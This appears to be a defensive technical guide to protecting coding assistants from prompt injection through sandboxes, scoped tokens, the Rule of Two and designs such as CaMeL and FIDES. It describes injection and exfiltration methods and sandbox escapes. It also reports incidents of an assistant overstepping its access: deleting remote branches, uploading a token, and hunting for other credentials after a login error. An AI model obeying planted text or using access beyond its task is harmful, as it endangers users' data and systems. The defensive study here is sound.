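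Choi and colleagues explain why existing defences fail here by dividing the model's input into instructions, trusted data and untrusted data. A comment's author field is trusted data because GitHub fills it in, while the comment's text is untrusted. In an ordinary injection, the model treats untrusted text as an instruction, whereas in agent data injection it treats untrusted text as trusted data and continues with the user's own task. Training a model to separate instructions from data therefore doesn't help, because the attack contains no injected instruction to refuse. A newer version of PromptGuard flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injections but none of the 108 data injections.

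*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) had already described a related problem, in which planted data contains no explicit instruction but the assistant acts on it while trying to help. For example, a user might ask for help installing a program, and the assistant might follow a false guide it found online. The attack can work even if the model correctly identifies the guide as a stranger's, so accurate author labels wouldn't prevent it.

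Choi and colleagues tested a defence that adds random characters to field names so that an attacker can't predict the genuine names. When a model only had to read values from structured data, this cut the attack success rate from 31–43% to at most 3%. In complete AgentDojo tasks, it cut the rate only from 49.1% to 28.7%, partly because an attacker could still add a fake entry to a list the model was totalling. Removing punctuation from outside text also worked in the simpler tests, but it damaged web addresses and file paths that the model needed.

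When a decision depends on who wrote something, an ordinary program should check the author before the model reads the text. For example, a script can fetch an issue's comments from GitHub and pass on only those from maintainers' accounts. An outsider's comment then never reaches the model, however well it imitates a maintainer's. A script can't filter outsiders' pull requests this way, because the outsider has to write the description, so a person should open the actual changes on GitHub before merging.

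## Limiting files, network and credentials

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow planted text, so a developer also needs to limit what a hijacked assistant can do. Willison (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, even though in a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Code with its automatic reviewer on. He wants to run assistants without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

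Willison gives the example of a library whose setup notes tell the assistant to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. Because the step looks like ordinary setup, he doubts that any version of the reviewer could stop it. Limits on what the helper can read and contact would reduce the damage even if nobody recognised the attack.

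### Listing what the assistant can reach

Suppose a developer maintains an open-source library and asks her assistant to fix the bug described in a new issue. The assistant runs under her account. Her GitHub token covers every repository she can open, including her employer's private ones. An MCP server she set up for another task still connects the assistant to her employer's production database.

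| Question | Her answer | What the bug fix needs |
|---|---|---|
| What does the assistant read, and who can write it? | The issue (anyone), the project's files (its maintainers), test output (authors of its dependencies) | All of it |
| What private data can it reach? | Private repositories, keys and password files in her home folder, the production database | None |
| Where can it write, delete or send? | Any file she can change, any repository she can write to, the database, any website | The project folder |

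All three rows together make up the lethal trifecta, and the first and third alone are enough to allow deletion. She needs the issue, so she should remove the private data and most of the destinations.

The same procedure works for other tasks. For each dangerous combination, the developer removes whichever part the task doesn't need. If the task needs every part, she can split the work into separate sessions or approve the risky actions herself. The list should include easily forgotten items such as environment variables, cloud logins left open in the shell, and MCP servers set up for all projects. Copilot CLI's `/sandbox policy` command and Claude Code's `/sandbox` panel show the file and network limits in force, but she has to check separately what each token and connected service allows.

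### The Rule of Two and ordinary coding

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, no assistant session should combine more than two of the three properties described earlier. Meta labels these A (untrusted input), B (access to sensitive systems or private data) and C (the ability to change things or communicate externally).

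If a task needs all three without starting again from an empty context, the assistant shouldn't work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

| Property to remove | How a developer could do it | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Let the assistant read only text from trusted authors | Strangers' bug reports and most web pages |
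| B | Work in a disposable environment with public code and no secrets | Help with private code |
| C | Block outgoing connections and publish the result herself | Automatic installs and pull requests |

Meta's coding example removes A, the exposure to untrusted input. The assistant can change production systems, so Meta filters everything the assistant reads according to who wrote it, and people review material that the filter wrongly blocks. This suits a company that knows who wrote its code and documents, but it would be of little use to an open-source project that relies on bug reports from strangers.

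One objection is that ordinary coding needs all three properties. An assistant fixing a customer's bug in a private product reads an outsider's text, opens private code and changes files. Taken literally, property C applies whenever the assistant edits anything. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background tasks where asking for approval is disruptive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

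The whole task does need all three properties, as the objection says, but the assistant rarely needs them all at once. Meta lets an assistant start with internet access and no private data, then gain access to internal systems once it can no longer communicate externally. The assistant can't switch back, because planted text may still be in its context and could get it to misuse a restored connection. For the private product, the developer could have the assistant fetch the bug report and dependencies first, then disconnect its commands and tools from the network before it opens the code. She would review and push the fix herself. The assistant would still change files, but only in a copy she can restore. The program would still contact the model's provider.

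The rule allows A and C together, so it doesn't prevent deletion. In Meta's examples of this combination, the assistant works in a test environment or a restricted browser, where there is little to lose. A developer applying the rule should treat files she can't risk losing as sensitive, even if they contain no secrets. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to giving each program as little access as possible.

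### How a sandbox enforces the limits

A sandbox's limits apply to a command and every process it starts, so Willison's malicious helper would face the same restrictions as the tests.

A sandbox usually lets commands write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. Within the project, it also protects files that control the assistant or the editor. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to `.mcp.json`, the `.claude` settings files, the `.vscode` folder and Git's hooks, among others.

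Network limits usually depend on a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on a command's behalf. In Claude Code, they work as follows:

1. The sandbox gives the command no direct route to the internet.
2. The command asks the proxy to connect to a host, such as a package registry.
3. The proxy compares the host's name with lists of allowed and denied domains. A new domain normally needs approval from the user or the automatic reviewer.
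4. If the name passes, the proxy also checks that it doesn't lead to a local address, such as the one from which cloud machines fetch their own credentials.

File and network limits depend on each other. A command with open network access could send out any private key it can read, and a command with unlimited write access could alter another program to get network access later.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file and web tools follow permission rules, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox would therefore not have confined Anthropic's flawed Git MCP server, which could erase files outside its repository. Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container or in its separate sandbox runtime to confine all of these.

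Users can also weaken a sandbox by approving exceptions. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot can rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox if the user or an automatic reviewer approves it. Claude Code and Copilot have settings that turn these retries off. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if it can't start one, for example because a component is missing. Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit instead.

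Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* overstates the protection sandboxing gives when it claims that even a successful injection is "fully isolated". Anthropic's current documentation says that a sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary", and Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that a sandbox doesn't guarantee that no data leaves the machine.

In July 2026, researchers at Pillar Security reported sandbox failures in several coding assistants, including Cursor, Codex and two Google products. Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products, and OpenAI paid a bounty. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google considered two findings in its Antigravity editor hard to exploit, lowered their severity and did not patch them. Pillar objected that the attacks only needed a developer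 to trust a malicious repository, which is easy to do by mistake. Techzine adds that the vendors have resolved a flaw shared by Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Sandboxes therefore need updates like other software, and it is safer to keep valuable credentials out of the machine or container where the assistant runs.

### Default settings in four products

The table shows the default limits on shell commands that an assistant runs on the developer's machine. For Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the middle rows apply only after the user turns on the sandbox.

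| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On | On for most commands in the recommended mode | Off |
| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders, some build caches |
| Private files commands can read | Almost the whole disk, including credential files | Depends on the settings, which can block files such as `.env` | Files outside the project, including SSH keys | Selected tool folders, including tokens for package registries |
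| Internet access | New domains need approval | Off | Open to a built-in list of domains | Open |
| Local Git history | Writable | Read-only | Writable | Writable |
| First changes to make | Turn the sandbox on, block reads outside the project, turn off unsandboxed retries | Block reads of secret files | Limit reads to the workspace and remove the built-in domains | Turn the sandbox on and list the allowed hosts |

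Codex has the most restrictive defaults of the four. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox with no network access and a read-only `.git` folder. A hijacked command therefore can't erase commits the developer hasn't pushed yet, but ordinary commits also need approval. Turning on `network_access` gives commands unrestricted internet access unless the user also turns on `network_proxy`, which enforces a list of domains. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes an example profile that allows work on a project but blocks reads of its `.env` files, which often contain passwords.

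Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a mode that runs shell commands in the sandbox where possible and sends riskier calls to an automatic reviewer. Cursor has a separate protection against automatic file deletion. Since 1 October 2026, users have been able to require approval for reads outside the project, but Cursor still allows these reads by default.

According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, sandboxed commands can write to the project's `.cursor/rules` and `.cursor/skills` folders. Planted text could therefore get the agent to run a command that saves instructions there for later sessions. Claude Code protects its equivalent skills folder. A project's own `sandbox.json` can also add writable folders and allowed domains, so a developer should read it before opening unfamiliar code in Cursor.

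GitHub (2026) released Copilot's local sandbox as a public preview on 2 June. When enabled, Copilot CLI's sandbox covers MCP servers as well as shell commands, unlike Claude Code's. But it leaves internet access open by default, so it protects data better against deletion than theft. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains that adding a single "allow" rule blocks almost every host not on the list. On Windows, some programs can still bypass these rules. Microsoft's *Secure AI-assisted development in VS Code* notes that Copilot's sandbox in Visual Studio Code also leaves outgoing connections open by default.

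These defaults change often, so a company should set its own limits centrally instead of relying on them. All four vendors offer settings that administrators can enforce.

### Why an allowed domain can still be an exit

A list of allowed domains controls which hosts a command can contact, but usually not what it does there. Cursor's rules, for example, ignore everything in a web address after the domain, so a rule that allows downloading a library from `github.com` also allows uploading private code to a stranger's repository on the same site.

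Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can create a path for exfiltration. Anyone with a GitHub account can receive uploads there. Removing the developer's own token doesn't fully prevent this, because an attacker could supply credentials for an account they control. An assistant may also try to upload data without an attacker's involvement. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an assistant tried to share a script for debugging by posting it on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing snippets.

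Cursor's built-in list includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `npmjs.org` and all of `googleapis.com`. Anyone can register to publish packages on `npmjs.org`, and `googleapis.com` includes Google's rentable cloud storage. The list makes installation convenient but protects secrets poorly against an attacker who plans for it.

There are several ways to narrow these exits, roughly in order of effort:

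1. Install dependencies first, then turn the network off. Codex's cloud version works this way by default: a setup phase has internet access, and the assistant then works offline.
2. Use a company package server that allows downloads but not uploads, and block the public registries.
3. Run a proxy that decrypts requests and allows only downloads from named repositories. This gives the most control, but someone has to maintain it, and some tools won't accept its certificate.

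The developer also has to check for network access that the sandbox's domain list doesn't cover. In Claude Code, that list doesn't limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages, so the tool needs its own permission rules. Codex's web search uses OpenAI's stored index by default instead of fetching live pages, which also reduces the assistant's exposure to planted text.

### Narrower credentials

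A sandbox can't protect a remote service if the assistant has a valid login for it and permission to connect. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential might give access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised.

Broad access is risky even without an attacker. In incidents logged by Anthropic, Claude deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Narrower credentials could have prevented the branch deletion and the attempted database change, and made the token upload less serious.

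**One repository per token.** GitHub lets developers limit a token to a single repository and certain actions, such as reading issues. Any broader token, like the one in the GitHub MCP demonstration, has to be out of the assistant's reach. Anthropic describes an assistant that met a login error and began searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens.

**Read-only database roles** still allow data leaks, as Supabase's read-only mode does, so each role should also cover only the tables the task needs, preferably in a test database.

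A token that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who finds it the next day. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx compromise still worked a day later. A short lifetime gives little protection while the assistant is running, because a hijacked assistant can misuse the token within seconds.

**Secrets outside the assistant's environment.** Commands can use a credential without having access to its value. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, Copilot CLI gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real GitHub credential. When a command sends a request to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real value. Docker similarly keeps Cursor's login on the host machine, outside the sandbox. Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the assistant starts.

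Claude Code can also use placeholders, but it protects only the credentials a user lists and relies on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. In Copilot CLI, a command that the user allows to run outside the sandbox may receive the real secrets.

A placeholder prevents theft of the token but not misuse. If the real token grants access to every private repository, a hijacked command can still request their contents from GitHub, and the proxy will add the token to the request. Copilot restricts Git credentials to their original repository, but restricts the token for GitHub's command-line tool only to GitHub's own hosts. That token therefore needs a narrow scope even though the command never receives it.

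### The bug fix under three setups

The table uses the earlier example of the developer with the public library, in the case where the issue contains a planted instruction and the assistant obeys it completely.

In the first setup, the assistant has all the access listed in her inventory. In the second, a sandbox encloses the whole assistant, including its file tools and local MCP servers. The assistant can read and write only in the project and temporary folders, and the `.git` folder is read-only. It can connect to its model, GitHub, a package registry and the remote MCP server for the database, but it still has the broad GitHub token.

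The third setup adds narrower credentials. The GitHub token can only read this one repository, and a proxy holds it. The database login is read-only and works only on a test database with invented records.

| What is at risk | Full access | Sandbox | Sandbox and scoped tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted edits in the project | Could delete | Could delete | Could delete |
| Unpushed commits | Could delete | Protected | Protected |
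| Files elsewhere on her machine | Could delete or leak | Protected | Protected |
| Branches on GitHub | Could delete, unless GitHub protects them | Same as full access | Protected |
| Her employer's private repositories | Could leak | Could leak through GitHub | Protected |
| Production database | Could delete or leak | Could delete or leak through the MCP server | Protected |
| The GitHub token | Could leak | Could leak | Protected |

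The sandbox protects her machine, and the narrower credentials protect the services she uses. She could get part of the third setup in a few minutes by disconnecting the database server, which the bug fix doesn't need.

Uncommitted edits remain at risk in every setup because the assistant has to be able to change the project's files. Committing them before the session protects them, as long as the assistant can't alter the `.git` folder. None of these limits would prevent the assistant from putting a vulnerability into the fix itself, so she has to read the changes before she commits and publishes them.

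If the library's code were private, even the third setup could leak it, because the assistant could read the project folder and connect to GitHub. To prevent this, she would need to have the assistant fetch the issue and dependencies first, then cut off its access to GitHub, the registry and the MCP server before it opens the code.

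## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the actions

Sandboxes and narrow tokens limit what an assistant can do once the model follows planted text, but a hijacked assistant can still misuse any access the task needs. Some researchers have therefore designed assistants in which outside text can't determine the assistant's actions, even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. These designs aim for guarantees rather than lower attack success rates. However, the assistants complete fewer tasks and use more computation, and someone has to write the rules they follow.

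### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The designer assumes that an attacker may control the quarantined model at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between the two models.

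Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and shows it to the user when the privileged model requests that step. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

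The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer directly to the privileged model only if it can check the answer, for example when the answer must come from a fixed list of categories. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that let outside text through could undo the protection.

The design also has a weakness, which Willison learned of two years later from the CaMeL researchers. His *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) repeats their example, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document without seeing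 the address, so the attacker gets the document without changing any of the assistant's actions.

### Six patterns, and how few suit coding

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this. The coding examples in the table are new.

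| Pattern | How it works | Coding example | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | A chat command that starts a build | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside text | Read today's commits, then post a summary to the team | Change the summary |
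| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer | Mark each issue as a crash or not, then count the crashes | Get its own issue marked wrongly |
| Dual LLM | The two-model design | Summarise an issue without showing it to the privileged model | Change the summary |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before reading outside text | Fetch an issue, extract a version number, look up that release | Supply a false version number |
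| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Turn a pasted error message into a search, then drop the message | Distort the search |

The split triage workflow follows the same principle as map-reduce, because the model that reads the issue can return only a label and a number.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of assistant. For a software engineering assistant, they use only the two-model design. A quarantined model reads outside documentation and code and converts them into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. The model that writes the code sees this description but not the original, so it misses the explanations and worked examples that are much of what makes documentation useful. The protection isn't absolute, since the paper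 says only that an injection is "unlikely" to survive the formatting.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose assistants built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommends building assistants for specific jobs instead. That advice is much easier to follow for issue triage than for debugging.

### CaMeL: a program with a record of where each value came from

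CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, fixes the weakness in Willison's design by checking the values as well as the actions. Willison describes how it handles a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, gets the address from it and sends the reminder.
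2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the step that extracts the address, it gives the email to a quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it carries the email's tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching email is always allowed. Sending is allowed only if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise the user has to approve it.

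In the meeting-notes attack, the attacker's address would carry the notes' tags, so the policy would block the message or require the user's confirmation.

CaMeL finished 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security. The other 23% are tasks it could not finish under its policies, rather than successful attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL that separates the effect of the policies from that of the two-model design. In one category of tests with the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 injections succeeded with policy checking off. With it on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the number of completed tasks collapsed. Hiding text from the planner therefore gave little protection in that category without rules about which values a call may use. The same paper claims near-perfect security with no loss of completed tasks for another system, RANDORI, so the collapse may be avoidable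 on office-style tasks.

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant on the median AgentDojo task. The paper also found that a filter called Sanitizer used about half the undefended assistant's input tokens and was at least as secure as CaMeL. That comparison may overstate the filter's security, since other filters did badly against adaptive attacks. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to operate a computer screen, output tokens rose about 35-fold on 17 tasks, although the total cost was only $5.40.

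The privileged model also has to know what format each tool's output will have, because it writes the code to process that output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this information, which had to be added to get reasonable performance. The paper calls this a modest, one-time addition. That seems fair for a service with a fixed format, such as an issue tracker, but the output of a shell command depends on the command and the project.

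### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, makes a similar check but lets the planning model read outside text when necessary, though this has a drawback. It labels every piece of data with its integrity and confidentiality (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Integrity is trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read it.

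When the assistant produces new data z from x and y, the label of z combines their labels:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔, called the join, keeps the stricter side of each part. The result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted, and its readers are the people who may read both:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carl may read a design document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read a bug report, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of the two. The rule applies even if the summary contains nothing from the design document, because nobody can tell exactly which inputs influenced a model's output.

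Before each tool call, ordinary code checks one or both of these conditions:

- **Trusted action.** For a call with consequences, such as a payment or a deletion, the decision to make the call and its arguments must be trusted. A policy can relax this for some arguments. For example, it can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message.
- **Permitted flow.** If the call sends data with permitted readers S to a place that the people in R can read, then R must be a subset of S.

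A decision is trusted only if everything the planning model has read so far is trusted. FIDES therefore hides any tool result that would lower the context's label and gives the model a variable name instead. The model can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about its contents. It can also open the variable, but this makes the context untrusted, so every later call fails the trusted-action condition.

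A system can limit a quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. FIDES records this limit in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer derived from untrusted text where it would reject a sentence.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are unweighted averages across the benchmark's four task groups. The injection counts leave out cases that Costa's team judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

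| Assistant | Successful injections | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50.0% |

The policy checks alone stopped every injection but made the assistant less useful, and the hidden variables recovered some of that usefulness. With full protection, the assistant still completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary one without checks. The loss was smaller with a stronger model. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better than the table suggests.

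Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels already matched the attacks. The zeros therefore show only that the checks work when the labels are right. A developer labelling a real project doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

### "Fix the bug in issue 42"

Suppose a developer maintains a public library that her employer's private billing application uses. She asks the assistant to fix the bug in issue 42, reproduce it with the billing application, and open a pull request on the library. A stranger wrote the issue. The assistant uses FIDES-style labels, and its policy requires both conditions for anything published. She and the policy's author also allow untrusted content into a scratch copy of the library.

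| Step | Trust | Who may read the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch issue 42 into a variable | Untrusted | Anyone | Passes |
| 2. Have the quarantined model extract the name of the faulty function | Untrusted | Anyone | Passes |
| 3. Find that function in the library | Untrusted | Anyone | Passes |
| 4. Find where the billing application calls it | Untrusted | Staff | Passes |
| 5. Have the quarantined model draft a patch and a description | Untrusted | Staff | Passes |
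| 6. Save the patch in the scratch copy | Untrusted | Staff | Passes under the exception |
| 7. Run the tests | Untrusted | Staff | Passes, but needs a sandbox |
| 8. Open the public pull request | Untrusted | Staff | Blocked |

Step 3 returns untrusted data even if the maintainers have reviewed the library's code, because the search term came from the issue. The tests need a sandbox because they run a patch that a stranger's text has influenced, and labels don't control what a program does once it runs.

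If the issue says to delete the release branch, nothing happens, because the privileged model never reads the issue and the plan has no deletion step. If the issue asks for the billing application's passwords, the quarantined model might copy any passwords it finds in the code into the description. Step 8 then fails the permitted-flow condition, because the pull request is public and only staff may read the draft. Labels also prevent the kind of leak shown in the GitHub MCP demonstration, where each call was permitted on its own, because they carry forward the history of earlier calls.

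Step 8 would fail even if the draft contained no secrets and the issue contained no attack. The developer would have to read and approve the draft herself, or leave the billing application out of the job. Even then, the policy would need to accept an untrusted patch as the content of a pull request, or no assistant could publish a fix for a stranger's bug report. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser policy for tools that send data out, which requires only one of the two conditions. Because the developer asked for the pull request, such a policy could let the assistant publish the draft, passwords included, unless it also required the draft to be trusted.

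The larger problem is that the privileged model has to guess the plan. It wrote all eight steps without reading the issue, which might be about a crash, a slow query or a spelling mistake. If the tests fail at step 7, the right next step depends on their output, which the model can't read either. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. They make up 5% to 44% of the tasks in AgentDojo, depending on which of its four groups is measured, but debugging consists almost entirely of them.

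The privileged model can send the quarantined model narrow questions such as "Did the tests pass?", which has a yes-or-no answer, unlike "Why did they fail?" It can also open the test output itself, but every later consequential call then needs the developer's approval. A third option is to write a program in which the untrusted text determines the actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes two tests in which CaMeL did this after a user asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools were called, and the injection succeeded with policy checking off. A developer who asks an assistant to "follow the steps in the issue" is making the same kind of request.

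### Adapting the designs to coding

One response to these problems is to ask for approval less often. Kolluri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. Its planning model has access to the policies, so it can avoid opening untrusted variables needlessly. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text, which makes that text trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten calls. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. These measurements included no attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request.

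The developer would read issue 42 and endorse it, and the assistant could then debug freely until it needed more outside text. This works only if she reads the exact text the model will receive. An issue can contain text that GitHub's page hides, so the assistant would have to show her the raw source. She would also have to endorse the test output, which can run to thousands of lines.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that comparisons like the one in the FIDES table are unfair because they measure what the protected assistant finishes alone against an undefended assistant that, in a real product, would often stop to ask for permission. This is a good point about products that ask often, but it applies less to developers who have turned the permission prompts off.

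CapScope, which Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) present in *Authority Is Not a String*, was designed for coding. It lets the model read the issue, the code and the test output, and decide what to do next. But before the model reads any of these, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the developer's request and the project's file names. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed list of permissions. Each permission has an effect type (read, write or run) and a test on the arguments, such as whether a path lies inside `src/`. A tool call runs only if the assistant making it holds a permission of the right type whose test accepts the arguments.

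The main assistant gives parts of the job to other assistants, each with only some of the permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a poisoned test prints an official-looking note that a signing key has changed, with a replacement that would let the attacker forge login tokens. The assistant that runs the tests may treat the note as genuine, but it has no permission to edit source files.

Bouras and colleagues ran five Python repair tasks with injections in five places, such as the README and the test output. The attacker's action ran in 3 of 75 trials with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 under the other permission systems they tried. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, and the others completed 68 to 72. CapScope reduced usefulness far less than FIDES did, although five tasks are few and the two tests had nothing in common.

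CapScope achieves this with weaker guarantees. If the assistant that edits the source reads the false note itself, perhaps in a code comment, it has permission to replace the key. CapScope doesn't protect secrets either, because permitted search commands can read files outside the permitted folders and a permitted write can move those files' contents. The paper recommends adding a sandbox. An attacker who controls a repository can also choose its file names, which the preliminary model call reads, and the tests did not cover this route.

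Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, criticise plan-first designs for the same reason that issue 42 is difficult, and propose relaxing the separation. Their Explore Agent, which can't act, reads everything and guides a Safe Agent, which acts but never reads the issue. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done and may send it a short hint about what to do next. A program truncates or blocks hints above a set length, and a detector screens the rest.

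The security depends on the observation that successful injections against the strongest current models tend to be long. Hu and colleagues report high task completion and successful defence on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues to fix, with injected instructions to write or delete a file. This is evidence that attacks succeed less often, but not a guarantee, because a better short injection would weaken the defence. A short hint can also contain a false fact, such as the wrong file to change. In the coding version, the Safe Agent reads the repository and the output of its own commands, so the limit on hints doesn't protect it from a poisoned file or test.

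### What "provable" covers

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy, which means secret data can't flow directly into public output. If the assistant carries out the same sequence of steps on two computers with the same public data but different secrets, everything it writes to public places will be identical.

The proof doesn't cover what an outsider can learn by seeing which actions the assistant takes. If it opens a public ticket only when a private file mentions a security flaw, the ticket's existence reveals that the file mentions one, whatever the ticket contains. The timing of requests can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because ruling out these leaks would in practice mean forbidding almost any public action after the assistant had read something private.

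The guarantees also depend on assumptions that earlier attacks violated. FIDES treats the user's messages and the tool descriptions as trusted, so its proof does not cover a poisoned MCP tool description or an error message that the developer pastes into her request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps in CaMeL: trust in the initial prompt, manipulated output, and side channels such as timing. The guarantees also require every tool call to pass through the checks, but a hook or a local MCP server running its own code bypasses them.

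The policy itself has to be right, and no proof can establish that it is. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must write and maintain the policies, and that too many approval requests will tire them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with such rules himself. If a policy lets untrusted text name the package to install, an attacker can choose the package even when the system enforces the policy correctly.

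False values are the most important remaining attack for coding. A quarantined model can return the wrong version number, identify the wrong function as the source of a bug, or report that failing tests passed. Restricting its output to yes or no leaves no room for an instruction, but one false "yes" is enough for an attack to succeed if the next step is to merge the code. Agent data injection also relies on false values, and labels help against it only where the policy refuses to act on untrusted values. In the issue 42 example, the policy has to let a stranger's text influence the patch, so the patch could pass every check and still contain a deliberate vulnerability.

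A developer whose vendor advertises provable security should therefore ask which tool calls the policy covers, who assigns the labels, and which arguments may come from untrusted text. If those arguments include source code or package names, a person still has to check them before anyone uses them.

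## Reviewing actions before they run

In the issue 42 example, a person had to decide whether to publish a patch based on a stranger's bug report. Most coding assistants ask users to make far more decisions than that, by showing a permission prompt before each tool call that could do harm. Users approve almost all of these prompts, so vendors have begun to use an automatic reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks the assistant's actions in the user's place.

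### Prompts, allowlists and bypass modes

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. Users can reduce the number of prompts with an allowlist of commands that run without asking. They add to it by writing rules or by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. They can also skip all prompts with `bypassPermissions`. Codex's Full Access mode removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

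An allowlist rule usually matches the beginning of a command. A rule for `git status` lets the assistant do little more than check which files have changed, but a rule for `python` lets it do almost anything, because it can run any Python script, whatever the script contains. Such a script can delete folders, read private keys or contact any website. Rules for Node, Ruby or a package manager's "run" command have the same effect.

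OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules over broad ones, such as a rule for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, rather than one for `python` or `curl`. Even the `cargo test` rule allows any code in the tests to run, including tests the assistant has just written.

Broad allow rules are common. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reported that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, but it did not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone with a rule has one that allows nearly everything; otherwise, about a quarter of all users do. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission prompts bypassed.

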